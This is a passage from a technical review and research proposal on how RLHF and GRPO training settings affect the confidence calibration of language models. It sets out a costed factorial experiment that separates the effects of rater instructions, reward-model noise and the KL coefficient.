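The closest thing to a calibration measurement is the entropy of the model's choices on two social bias tests. Each item offers two sentences, and an unbiased model would give them equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit.

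| Model (175 billion parameters) | Winogender | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.74 bits | 0.41 bits |
| After SFT | 0.50 bits | 0.24 bits |
| After PPO | 0.62 bits | 0.33 bits |
| After PPO with pretraining data | 0.74 bits | 0.41 bits |

With the mix, entropy returned to its level before fine-tuning. But when a prompt asked for respectful answers, entropy on CrowS-Pairs was still 0.24 bits, compared with 0.36 for GPT-3. These items have no correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether confidence matched accuracy. The figures suggest that the mix can counteract sharpening, and that SFT narrowed the model's choices more than PPO did.

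### Learning rate and number of updates

A higher learning rate or more updates should bring the model closer to the optimum of its objective. The reward determines whether that raises or lowers confidence. *Beyond Reverse KL* found that calibration error grew as preference training went on.

When the reward includes a scoring rule, longer training can improve the Brier score while lowering accuracy. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. Accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. The best policy under that reward loses no accuracy, so the decline must come from how the optimisation proceeded. On one dataset, a model ended up stating only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but a larger model did not.

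No study covered here varied the learning rate alone and measured calibration. In OpenAI's tests with the smaller InstructGPT models, every PPO run with a rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged unless it included pretraining data. Below that level, runs with different rates will generally have moved different distances from the starting model by the same step, so comparing them at equal KL divergence or equal reward would be fairer than at equal steps.

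### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The clearest measured effect comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the effect of this division when a model forecasts random events. The model states a probability and its reward is the log score, so an honest forecast has the highest expected reward.

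The first experiment used artificial data, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A minimal model chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B forecast whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The model was tested on genes absent from its training.

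The comparison included PPO, GRPO without the division, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Artificial data, ECE | Artificial data, AUROC | Gene data, ECE | Gene data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
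| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

With any forecast above 50% counted as a "yes", accuracy was about 75% for all four on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on the gene data. GRPO learned which outcome was more likely but not by how much. On the artificial data, it forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Rates above one half average about 75%, so a forecast of 99% is about 24 points too high on average, which matches the ECE.

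A group of four forecasts shows the cause. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model samples forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table gives each forecast's expected advantage, averaged over the 70% of cases in which the event happens and the 30% in which it doesn't.

| Forecast | Expected advantage without the division | Expected advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
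| 60% | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes training discourage the honest forecast and favour 90%, whereas the honest forecast does best without the division. When the event happens, the four log scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores far worse than the rest, which raises the standard deviation to 0.52. Dividing by these standard deviations makes the 90% forecast's gain when the event happens more than six times as large, from 0.19 to 1.28, but only about doubles its loss when the event doesn't happen, from 0.79 to 1.53.

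The push also feeds on itself. Let $p$ be the true probability and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviations of the scores when the event does and doesn't happen. In a large group, the division makes training aim at a distorted probability $\tilde p$ with odds of

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{(1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

If the forecasts lie close together around a value $m$, the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ is approximately $(1-m)/m$, which gives

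$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Training therefore moves a correct forecast of 70% toward 84%, then 93%, then 97%. The forecast eventually reaches the highest available value if the true probability is above one half, and the lowest if it is below. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias for the Brier score and conjectured that other proper scoring rules would share it. For closely spaced forecasts, their conjecture follows from the ratio above, which is the same for every smooth, strictly proper score.

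The reported GRPO figures for the gene data are from step 180, the end of training. GRPO's reward on validation data had started falling much earlier, so a developer who stopped training then would have seen less damage.

### When the division flattens or shifts a forecast

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$ and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, training aims at

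$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distortion depends on the standard deviations and need not increase confidence. Take true probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Standard deviations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would flatten the target to one third each. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the target becomes 20%, 60% and 20%, and a different outcome is now the favourite.

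In practice, Ye and colleagues saw only sharpening. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and forecast real events, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward, and ran each version with and without the division. The division made both scores progressively worse during training but left the accuracy of the top forecast about the same. Most of the decline in score came from forecast probabilities that didn't match how often events happened. Their formula assumes a large group and fixed evidence, so it describes the direction of each update, not where a full training run ends.

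### Clipping range and passes per batch

Bereket and Leskovec also tested these two settings on the artificial data. They made either one update or ten on each batch of responses, and with ten they set the clipping range to 0.2 or 0.001. Clipping has no effect with a single update, because the probabilities haven't yet changed when the algorithm compares them. ECE stayed at 0.239 for GRPO and between 0.002 and 0.008 for the other algorithms.

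This is good evidence that clipping doesn't bias a forecast when the reward is a proper score, but it is weaker evidence about preference training. Changing the speed of training can't make a model overconfident in the end if the reward is a log score, because the optimum is calibrated. But preference rewards often have an overconfident optimum, so any setting that gets the model closer to it in a given number of batches could raise confidence.

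Clipping might also favour answers that are already likely. A clipping range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% of its current value in each batch. At that rate, a token at 60% could approach 100% in three batches, while one at 1% would need 22 to reach 50%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this concentrates probability on the likeliest answers in preference training.

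### Advantages that ignore confidence

Removing the division doesn't necessarily protect the ranking of answers by confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 maths problems, using GRPO without the division or a KL penalty. Accuracy rose during training while AUROC fell. They measured confidence as the average log-probability per token and calculated AUROC by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

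They blame advantages that depend only on the reward. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\ell$ be its average log-probability per token. To a first approximation, GRPO then raises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1 - R_2)(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big]$$

over pairs of responses. This is the average margin by which correct responses beat wrong ones, and it can grow while the ranking gets worse. Suppose the margins in three pairs are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so that every pair is in the right order. If they change to 1.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.27, but only one pair in three is still in the right order.

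The paper's replacement gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order. It ignores correct responses to which the starting model gave a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it gave a very high probability, since these may be near misses. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.78 with this method and 0.63 with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model had 0.79 with this method and 0.54 with GRPO. Accuracy was similar or better. When the team used confidence to choose among several sampled answers, the larger model solved 38.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 33.3% with GRPO.

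Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that reward-only advantages "inevitably" conflict with calibration, but they prove only that maximising the average margin doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, not that AUROC must fall. AUROC also doesn't measure overconfidence, and they chose not to measure ECE because their confidence score isn't a probability of being right.

### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus should lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and a larger bonus did so in the entropy-coefficient sweep described earlier.

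*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) explains why the size of the entropy bonus is hard to set for a language model. The bonus pulls the model towards equal probability for every token in its vocabulary, and nearly all of those tokens are wrong at any given position. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the bonus has weight $\lambda$. At the optimum, the rewarded token is $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as each of the others. With 100,000 tokens, its probability is 18% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99.98% at $\lambda = 0.05$. With only four tokens, it is above 99.9% at both values. A small change in the weight could therefore move a language model from severe underconfidence to near certainty.

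In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a fixed coefficient, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200. His own method calculates entropy over only the most likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training. It improved accuracy on maths problems, but he didn't measure calibration.

### Measured and inferred effects

| Setting | Expected effect on confidence | Effect on calibration |
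|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | A smaller β raises it | Measured in preference training |
| Number of updates | More updates raise it under preference rewards | Measured in preference training |
| Learning rate | A higher rate acts like more updates | Inferred |
| Division by the standard deviation | Usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 | Measured for forecasts of random events |
| Clipping range | May favour answers that are already likely | Measured with a log-score reward, no effect; otherwise inferred |
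| Passes per batch | More passes move the model further | Measured with a log-score reward, no effect; otherwise inferred |
| Reward-only advantages | Can raise it for right and wrong answers | AUROC measured on maths problems; calibration gap inferred |
| Entropy bonus | Lowers it for right and wrong answers | Inferred from token probabilities |
| Pretraining data | Counteracts sharpening | Inferred from entropy |
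| LoRA instead of full training | Limits any change | Measured in SFT, inferred in preference training |

### Do the results carry over to learned reward models?

The experimental results on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards depend on outcomes that vary. The same 90% forecast earns a high reward when the event happens and a low one when it doesn't, and the division scales the two cases differently. A learned reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so this mechanism doesn't apply.

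The division can still affect confidence in another way. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.02. On a question where the reward model doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, its scores may differ only by noise, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ gives that noise more weight. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the division gives differences in reward less weight. This follows from the formula, but none of the experiments above tested it with a learned reward.

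The argument about reward-only advantages also applies to learned rewards, perhaps more strongly. Unlike a checkable reward, a reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one, and training then widens the margin in the wrong answer's favour.

Repairs that use a scoring rule are harder to transfer, because they need to know which answers are correct. Sahoo proposes adding a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence $\hat p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. He notes that open-ended responses usually have no such label, and suggests agreement between samples as a substitute, though a model that repeats the same mistake would pass that test. His penalty has a further flaw even where labels exist. For an answer with probability $a$ of being right, its expected value is

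$$-\big[a(1-\hat p) + (1-a)\hat p\big],$$

which is a straight line in $\hat p$. At $a = 0.8$ the best confidence is 100%, so the penalty would reward the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is best at 80%.

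## What experiment would separate raters, reward model and optimiser?

Researchers could separate the three causes by varying rater instructions, reward-model quality and β in the same experiment. Nobody seems to have done this, so the design below is a proposal. This factorial experiment sets each factor to one of two levels and tries every combination, so every run helps to estimate all three effects. It can also show whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, the effect of β should depend on how noisy the reward is.

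Leng and colleagues' comparison of PPO† with PPO-M is a partial precedent, because it changed only the reward model. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) is a closer one. In it, Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained reward models to score headings, lists and closing summaries higher or lower than before, then ran reinforcement learning 54 times to see how the policy changed. They measured formatting and length, not calibration, but much of their method could be used to study calibration.

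### The eight cells

| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | Ordinary helpfulness | Penalise confident errors and credit warranted hedges |
| Reward model | Trained on the raters' labels | Trained on the same labels with a quarter flipped at random |
| KL coefficient | Larger β | Smaller β |

The experiment tests every combination of three factors at two levels each, which makes eight cells. Every run starts from the same SFT checkpoint and uses PPO with the same prompts and settings. A good candidate is the checkpoint Wang and colleagues used, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fine-tuned on the public Tulu 3 conversations. A much weaker model might answer multiple-choice questions at close to chance, which would leave little to learn about calibration.

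The training prompts should cover all three kinds of confidence. Most can be ordinary requests, with some multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. About a quarter should ask for a confidence score, as in PPO†. Leng and colleagues found that performance on a conversation benchmark tended to fall as this share rose.

The main outcome is the calibration gap after training minus the gap at the SFT checkpoint, calculated separately for answer-token, sampling and stated confidence. The results should also include mean confidence and accuracy. For sampling confidence, Liu and colleagues drew 20 extra responses per question, because earlier work had found little benefit in drawing more. They also had a language model rate how decisive each claim sounded. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67, which is good enough to track hedging in prose as a secondary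 outcome.

### Two sets of instructions for the same pairs

Researchers would sample all the response pairs from the SFT checkpoint and randomly assign each rater to one of two sets of instructions. Both groups would judge the same pairs with the same pay, time and search tools. If only one group had an answer key, the comparison would mix the effect of the instructions with the effect of better information.

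The ordinary instructions would ask which response is more helpful. The calibration instructions would add two rules:

- A wrong answer stated plainly is much worse than the same answer with a hedge.
- A correct answer with an unneeded hedge is slightly worse than the same answer stated plainly.

Raters in both groups would choose between "much better" and "slightly better". For the reward model, these would count as preference probabilities of 95% and 73%, or Bradley-Terry reward gaps of 3 and 1. The worked example in the section on raters used the same gaps, and in that example the reward for hedging depended heavily on how many errors raters noticed.

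Some pairs should therefore contain errors the researchers already know about, to measure how many each group catches. Others should differ only in a hedge or a confidence score. With 500 such pairs per group, the difference between the groups' choices has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the instructions barely change these choices, the later stages can't test how the instructions affect a model.

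*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' choices enters the reward model and then changes the policy's odds. If the ordinary group prefers the hedged version in 47% of pairs and the group with calibration instructions prefers it in 60%, the reward gap changes from −0.12 to +0.41. At the exact optimum with β = 0.2, the odds of a hedge would be about 14 times as high under the calibration instructions. The actual change would also depend on the network and on how PPO trains it.

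Each group should have four separate panels of raters, with 3,000 pairs per panel, about as many as Wang and colleagues used for their original reward model. Each repeat of the experiment would use a different panel from each group. If every repeat used the same panels, their particular tastes would look like an effect of the instructions.

### Lowering reward-model quality without adding bias

Randomly flipping labels is a good way to make a reward model worse, because the text, the number of pairs and the training procedure all stay the same. In their study of reward-model ensembles, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels to match typical disagreement between human raters.

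Flipping labels shrinks the reward gap between two answers, as random choices by raters do. If raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels cuts the gap from 1.39 to 0.62. Without a correction, this would have the same effect as making β 2.2 times larger, and the worse reward model might appear to cause less overconfidence. Rescaling the rewards to restore the original gap fixes this and barely changes the bias towards confident wording. If raters prefer confident wording 60% of the time, its reward advantage is 0.41 with the original labels and 0.45 with flipped labels after rescaling.

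Wang and colleagues had a similar problem, because the spread of scores for one prompt differed by a factor of up to 1.56 between their altered reward models, and under RLOO a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. Some PPO code normalises the advantages, which prevents this effect on step size. But the balance between the reward and the KL penalty still depends on the reward's scale, so the rewards have to be rescaled even then.

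Coste and colleagues also tried reducing the amount of training data. However, a reward model trained on few examples may learn simple cues such as tone before it learns anything about correctness, so its bias could grow. Using a smaller reward model can change how fast the policy improves. Coste and colleagues had to double the number of PPO steps for their largest reward model because the policy improved more slowly with it. A comparison at equal steps would therefore confuse the quality of the reward model with the speed of training.

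Whatever the method, researchers should measure each reward model's bias toward confidence before training any policy. They can use both models to score the same answers with high and low stated confidence, and with and without hedges. If the average bonus for confidence differs noticeably after rescaling, the models differ in more than quality.

### Controls with known answers

With human raters, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can't measure a reward model's errors exactly. A gold reward model, as in the over-optimisation research described earlier, avoids this problem because its scores are treated as the true reward. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to label pairs for reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Labels then cost almost nothing, and a reward model's error on any response is the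 difference between its score and the gold model's, once both are on the same scale. A gold model can't show how people react to new instructions, so it can replace the raters only when testing reward noise and β.

The experiment also needs a positive control, a case where overconfidence should appear if the method works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a bias in a simple way: a second judge checks each response for a chosen feature, and the training code adds a fixed bonus when the feature is present. Here the feature would be a stated confidence of 90% or more, which a short program can detect.

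The bonus has to be large enough to have a measurable effect after training. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a planted preference measured about 0.5 in the reward model but only about 0.1 in the trained policy. In 200 steps, Wang and colleagues' policies moved about a quarter as far as the exact optimum implies. The table shows what this would mean for a model that states high confidence in half of its answers before training.

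| Bonus | Share with high confidence at the exact optimum | Share if the log-odds move a quarter as far |
|---|---|---|
| β | 73% | 56% |
| 3β | 95% | 68% |

If high-confidence answers average 95% and the others 65%, the smaller bonus would raise mean stated confidence in the last column by only about 2 percentage points, and the larger one by about 5. Four runs with the bonus and four without could probably detect the larger change but not the smaller one. If the larger bonus has no visible effect, a null result elsewhere in the experiment would be only weak evidence of no effect.

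Researchers could also plant the bonus in the reward model itself, as Wang and colleagues did. They took pairs of responses that differed in one feature, calculated the original reward gap $\Delta$, and retrained the reward model with $\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$ as the preference probability, where $\delta$ is the planted bonus. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with $\delta = 0$ to measure the effect of retraining alone. This version would test whether a bias in the labels survives both reward modelling and PPO.

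### Taking the optimiser out

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective without training a policy. They multiply the reference model's probability for each option by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward for answering with that option, and rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, show that the KL divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. For a one-letter answer, the sum has only one term, provided the response always ends after the letter.

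Let $G$ be the calibration gap. With a gold reward model, the total change splits into three parts:

$$G_{\text{PPO}} - G_{\text{ref}} = \underbrace{(G^*_{\text{gold}} - G_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{accurate reward}} + \underbrace{(G^*_{\text{learned}} - G^*_{\text{gold}})}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{PPO}} - G^*_{\text{learned}})}_{\text{optimiser}}.$$

Suppose a calibrated reference model gives its top answer 70% probability on a set of two-option questions, and β is 0.5. The gold reward is 0.4 higher for that answer than for the other, and the learned reward is 0.7 higher. After PPO, the model gives the same answer 86%.

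| Policy | Confidence | Calibration gap | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 0 | – |
| Exact optimum, gold reward | 83.9% | +0.139 | +0.139 |
| Exact optimum, learned reward | 90.4% | +0.204 | +0.066 |
| After PPO | 86.0% | +0.160 | −0.044 |

In this example, most of the overconfidence comes from the objective and some comes from reward error. PPO reduces the overconfidence by stopping before it reaches the optimum. With human raters there is no gold reward, so we can't separate the first two effects, but we can still measure the optimiser's effect.

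The optimiser's contribution will probably be negative in real runs too. Wang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting and trained for 400 steps at several values of β. At the exact optimum, cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should make the change in formatting about four times as large, but they estimated that in training it would settle at only 1.9 times as large. They suggest that training implicitly pulls the model towards its starting point, perhaps through clipping or finite step sizes.

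A negative value therefore doesn't show that PPO improves calibration. Researchers should calculate the difference at several points during training. If it rises towards zero and stays there, PPO was just slow to converge. If it becomes clearly positive, PPO is adding overconfidence that the reward and β don't explain.

The comparison is fair only on questions that PPO trained on, because the formula assumes the policy can respond to the reward on each question separately. On new questions, the difference would also reflect how the network generalises. Even on training questions, one network may be unable to match the optimum on all of them. The calculation must also use the same β and reward scaling as the training code.

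Longer answers are harder, because nobody can list every possible response. Researchers can sample from the reference model and give each response a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$, but a few responses soon dominate. If rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ samples carry about as much information as

$$n\,e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$$

equally weighted ones. At $s = 2\beta$, a thousand samples are worth about 18. This method could give rough estimates for sampling and stated confidence at the larger β, but probably not at the smaller one.

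### What each hypothesis predicts

| Proposed cause | Answer-token confidence | Sampling confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward confident wording | Little change between instructions | Little change between instructions | Lower with the calibration instructions, especially at small β |
| The reward model exaggerates the raters' taste for confidence | Little change | Little change | High in every cell, and higher than the raters' choices imply |
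| Noise in the reward model | Larger gap with flipped labels, by an amount that depends on β | The same, if errors favour an answer in all its wordings | Stated numbers stay the same, but the gap grows if accuracy falls |
| Small β sharpens the model | Higher at small β in every cell, as the exact optimum predicts | Usually higher | Higher only if the reward favours high numbers |
| PPO adds overconfidence of its own | Higher than the exact optimum | Probably higher | No clear prediction |

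The calibration instructions might even raise answer-token confidence. Raters who look harder for errors will choose correct answers more often, which increases the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. The calibration gap won't necessarily grow if accuracy rises as well.

The interaction between reward noise and β is the most distinctive prediction for answer tokens. The next table shows it for questions on which the reference model gives two options 50% each and the reward model has no real information. It lists mean confidence at the exact optimum, calculated with the noise formula from the section on reward models.

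| Standard deviation of reward noise | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.10 | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| Effect of doubling the noise | +4.7 points | +10.3 points |

Noise does more harm at the smaller β, and the interaction is nearly 6 points. But the pattern can reverse, as it does when noise doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. This adds about 10 points at β = 0.2 but only about 6 at β = 0.05, where confidence is already close to its maximum. Researchers should therefore measure the noise first, choose values of β at which the exact optimum leaves room for confidence to rise, and then write down the size and direction of the interaction they expect.

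Training might also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. In one example from *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias made the policy overconfident and its free-form answers less accurate, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Rater instructions that penalise confident errors could similarly lead to longer answers or more refusals, so each run should track length, refusals and hedging in the policy's own responses. Holding entropy fixed requires a further control.

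### How many runs?

With four repeats in each cell, the experiment has 32 runs. A main effect compares the average of 16 runs with the average of the other 16. A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, and it uses four groups of eight runs. If the calibration gap varies between repeats with a standard deviation of $s_{\text{run}} = 0.02$, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}} = 0.02\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16}} = 0.007, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = 0.02\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{8}} = 0.014.$$

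For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.9 times its standard error.

| Standard deviation between runs | Smallest detectable main effect | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.083 |

Thirty-two runs should therefore be enough to detect main effects of two or three percentage points, but not interactions that small. Detecting an interaction of 2 points would take about 16 repeats per cell, or 128 runs. Choosing suitable questions can help more than adding runs. If the reference model gives two options similar probabilities on only a third of the questions, the interaction of nearly 6 points on those questions shrinks to about 2 over the whole test. Researchers should decide in advance to test for the interaction on those questions alone, using the reference model's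 probabilities to select them.

The 0.02 is a guess, because no published study seems to report how much the calibration gap varies between repeats. Coste and colleagues saw so little variation in their PPO results that they used one seed for most of them, but Brown and colleagues found enough noise to obscure the relationship between reward and KL divergence. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, five repeats with the usual KL estimate gave widely varying rewards and divergences. A sensible plan is to run two repeats per cell, estimate the standard deviation from those 16 runs, and then decide how many more to add. The true standard deviation would probably lie between two-thirds and twice that estimate.

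The standard error of 0.007 also assumes that all 32 runs are independent, which is wrong for the comparison of instructions because the four runs that use one panel's labels share that panel's tastes. If differences between panels add a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error for instructions rises to 0.016. Recruiting more panels would then reduce it more than repeating PPO on the same labels. The analysis should include a separate term for each panel.

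Wang and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before the main runs. Under the plan, they would describe an arm but leave it out of the main test if more than 10% of its responses reached the length limit. This rule excluded the arms for two of their eight altered reward models, which had 48% and 30% of responses at the limit. They also averaged results over steps 160 to 200 instead of using only the last checkpoint, and doing the same should reduce noise here.

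### Cost and a cheaper first stage

A university group could afford the computing. Wang and colleagues' 54 main runs took 770 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 14 hours per run. Brown and colleagues' PPO runs with a model of 1 billion parameters took about five hours on four A100s, or 20 processor-hours each. At those rates, this experiment's 32 main runs and eight runs with planted bonuses would need roughly 570 to 800 processor-hours, plus some for evaluation. Failed and preliminary runs would add to this, as they did for Wang and colleagues, whose whole project took about 3,450 hours.

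OpenRLHF, TRL and verl provide free training code. Leng and colleagues used OpenRLHF, Brown and colleagues used TRL, and Wang and colleagues used verl. The ordinary prompts can come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The versions of CommonsenseQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA that Leng and colleagues used contain 3,038 multiple-choice test questions in total, and MMLU can provide more.

The raters would probably cost more than the computing. Two groups of four panels, with each panel judging 3,000 pairs, would make 24,000 judgements. These would cost £14,400 at the £0.60 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, but that rate left raters little time to check facts. Allowing ten minutes per pair at £13 an hour would raise the cost to £52,000.

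A first stage without any reinforcement learning could show whether this expense is worthwhile. One panel per group would make 6,000 judgements, for between £3,600 and £13,000. Researchers would train the reward models, measure their bias and noise, and calculate the exact optimum for a range of β. They could also forecast the change in stated confidence with a formula that Wang and colleagues tested:

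$$\text{change in } f \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\ r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Here $f$ is any measurable feature of a response, and the covariance is taken over several responses to the same prompt. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the length of training, and was between 41 and 49 for the main features after 200 steps. If $f$ is stated confidence minus correctness, the formula predicts how the calibration gap would differ between the two sets of instructions. Suppose half the responses to a typical prompt state 90% and half state 50%, both halves are equally accurate, and the calibration instructions lower the reward for stating 90% by only 0.01 relative to stating 50%. The covariance is then −0.001, so the gap should be 0.04 to 0.05 lower.

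Wang and colleagues made their forecasts from only 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent across starting models, and explained 82% of the variation in headings, list markers and length. Nobody has tested the formula on confidence. It also doesn't apply to answer-token or sampling confidence, because these are properties of the model's whole distribution, not of a single response. For answer-token confidence, researchers can use the exact optimum instead.

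Forecasts can also become wrong as training continues. Wang and colleagues used the same method to rank reward models by how far the policy's reward would exceed its true quality. The predicted ranking was nearly perfect after 20 to 30 training steps, but the actual order had reversed by step 200. A predicted effect close to zero would be a reason to rewrite the instructions before paying for more raters, but a large one might not last.

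If the forecast looks promising, a second stage could replace the raters with a gold reward model and vary only reward noise and β. Running each of the four conditions four times would take 16 runs, or about 230 to 320 processor-hours, and would give the first estimate of how much the calibration gap varies between repeats. After the full experiment, researchers could repeat the most informative conditions with a larger model, such as the public SFT version of Tulu-3-8B. Leng and colleagues trained a model of that size on four A100s.

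## How could the experiment rule out entropy collapse as the explanation?

Suppose the factorial experiment finds that a biased reward model leaves policies more overconfident than an accurate one. Under the entropy account, the bias does this only by lowering the entropy of the policy's output, so any other training that lowered entropy as much would cause the same overconfidence. Under the reward account, errors in the reward model also raise the calibration gap in some other way, for example by moving probability to wrong answers. Lower entropy and a larger gap at the final checkpoint would fit both accounts, so researchers need to change entropy and the reward model separately.

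### Why adjusting for entropy can mislead

A tempting shortcut is to put final entropy into a regression alongside the reward model, and see whether the reward model still matters. A small causal diagram shows why this can fail. Each arrow means "affects":

- Reward model → entropy → calibration gap. This is the entropy account.
- Reward model → calibration gap. This is the reward account.
- Accidents of training → entropy, and accidents of training → calibration gap.

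The accidents include anything that makes two runs with the same settings differ. One possible accident is that the training code and the text-generating code assign different probabilities to the same text. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that as this mismatch grew, token entropy collapsed in some cases and rose sharply in others.

Random assignment makes such accidents equally common with both reward models, but comparing only runs with equal entropy undoes this. Take an invented case in which neither the reward model nor entropy has any effect on the gap. The biased reward model lowers final entropy from 1.0 to 0.7 bits. An accident of size $u$ lowers entropy by $u$ bits and raises the gap by $0.2u$. A typical run with the biased reward model ends at 0.7 bits. A run with the accurate reward model ends there only after an accident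 of size 0.3, which adds 0.06 to its gap. At equal entropy, the biased reward model therefore seems to reduce overconfidence by 6 percentage points. A regression gives the same false result, however many runs it includes:

$$\text{gap} = 0.2 - 0.06 \times \text{biased reward model} - 0.2 \times \text{entropy}.$$

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the problem with the example of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If the class works, the students who still have little interest in politics afterwards are an unusually hard group to reach. Comparing them with uninterested students who never took the class could make the class look harmful. The bias can be of any size and in either direction. They found this kind of adjustment or selection in 35 of 75 experimental papers from three leading political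 science journals.

Measuring and adjusting for the accidents as well may not be enough. A reward model can change response length, which can affect both entropy and the gap. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) notes that when the treatment changes a shared cause of the intermediate variable and the outcome, the data can't separate the treatment's effect through the intermediate variable from the rest of its effect.

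### Controlling entropy during training

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests experiments that set both the treatment and the intermediate variable, or that randomly encourage a change in the intermediate variable if nobody can set it directly. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient is an encouragement, because the entropy it produces also depends on the reward. A controller, which adjusts its own strength during training, comes closer to setting entropy. The experiment would have four steps:

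1. Train policies with the accurate and the biased reward model as usual, and record the average entropy of each group at every step.
2. Train new policies with the accurate reward model, using a controller to make their entropy follow the path recorded for the biased one.
3. Train new policies with the biased reward model along the path recorded for the accurate one.
4. Train each kind of policy with the controller on its own recorded path. If calibration differs from step 1, the controller itself is affecting it.

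Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary runs end with gaps of 0.04 for the accurate reward model and 0.12 for the biased one. The two extreme cases would then give the following gaps.

| Reward model | Entropy path | Gap if entropy explains everything | Gap if entropy explains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Accurate | Biased | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Biased | Accurate | 0.04 | 0.12 |
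| Biased | Biased | 0.12 | 0.12 |

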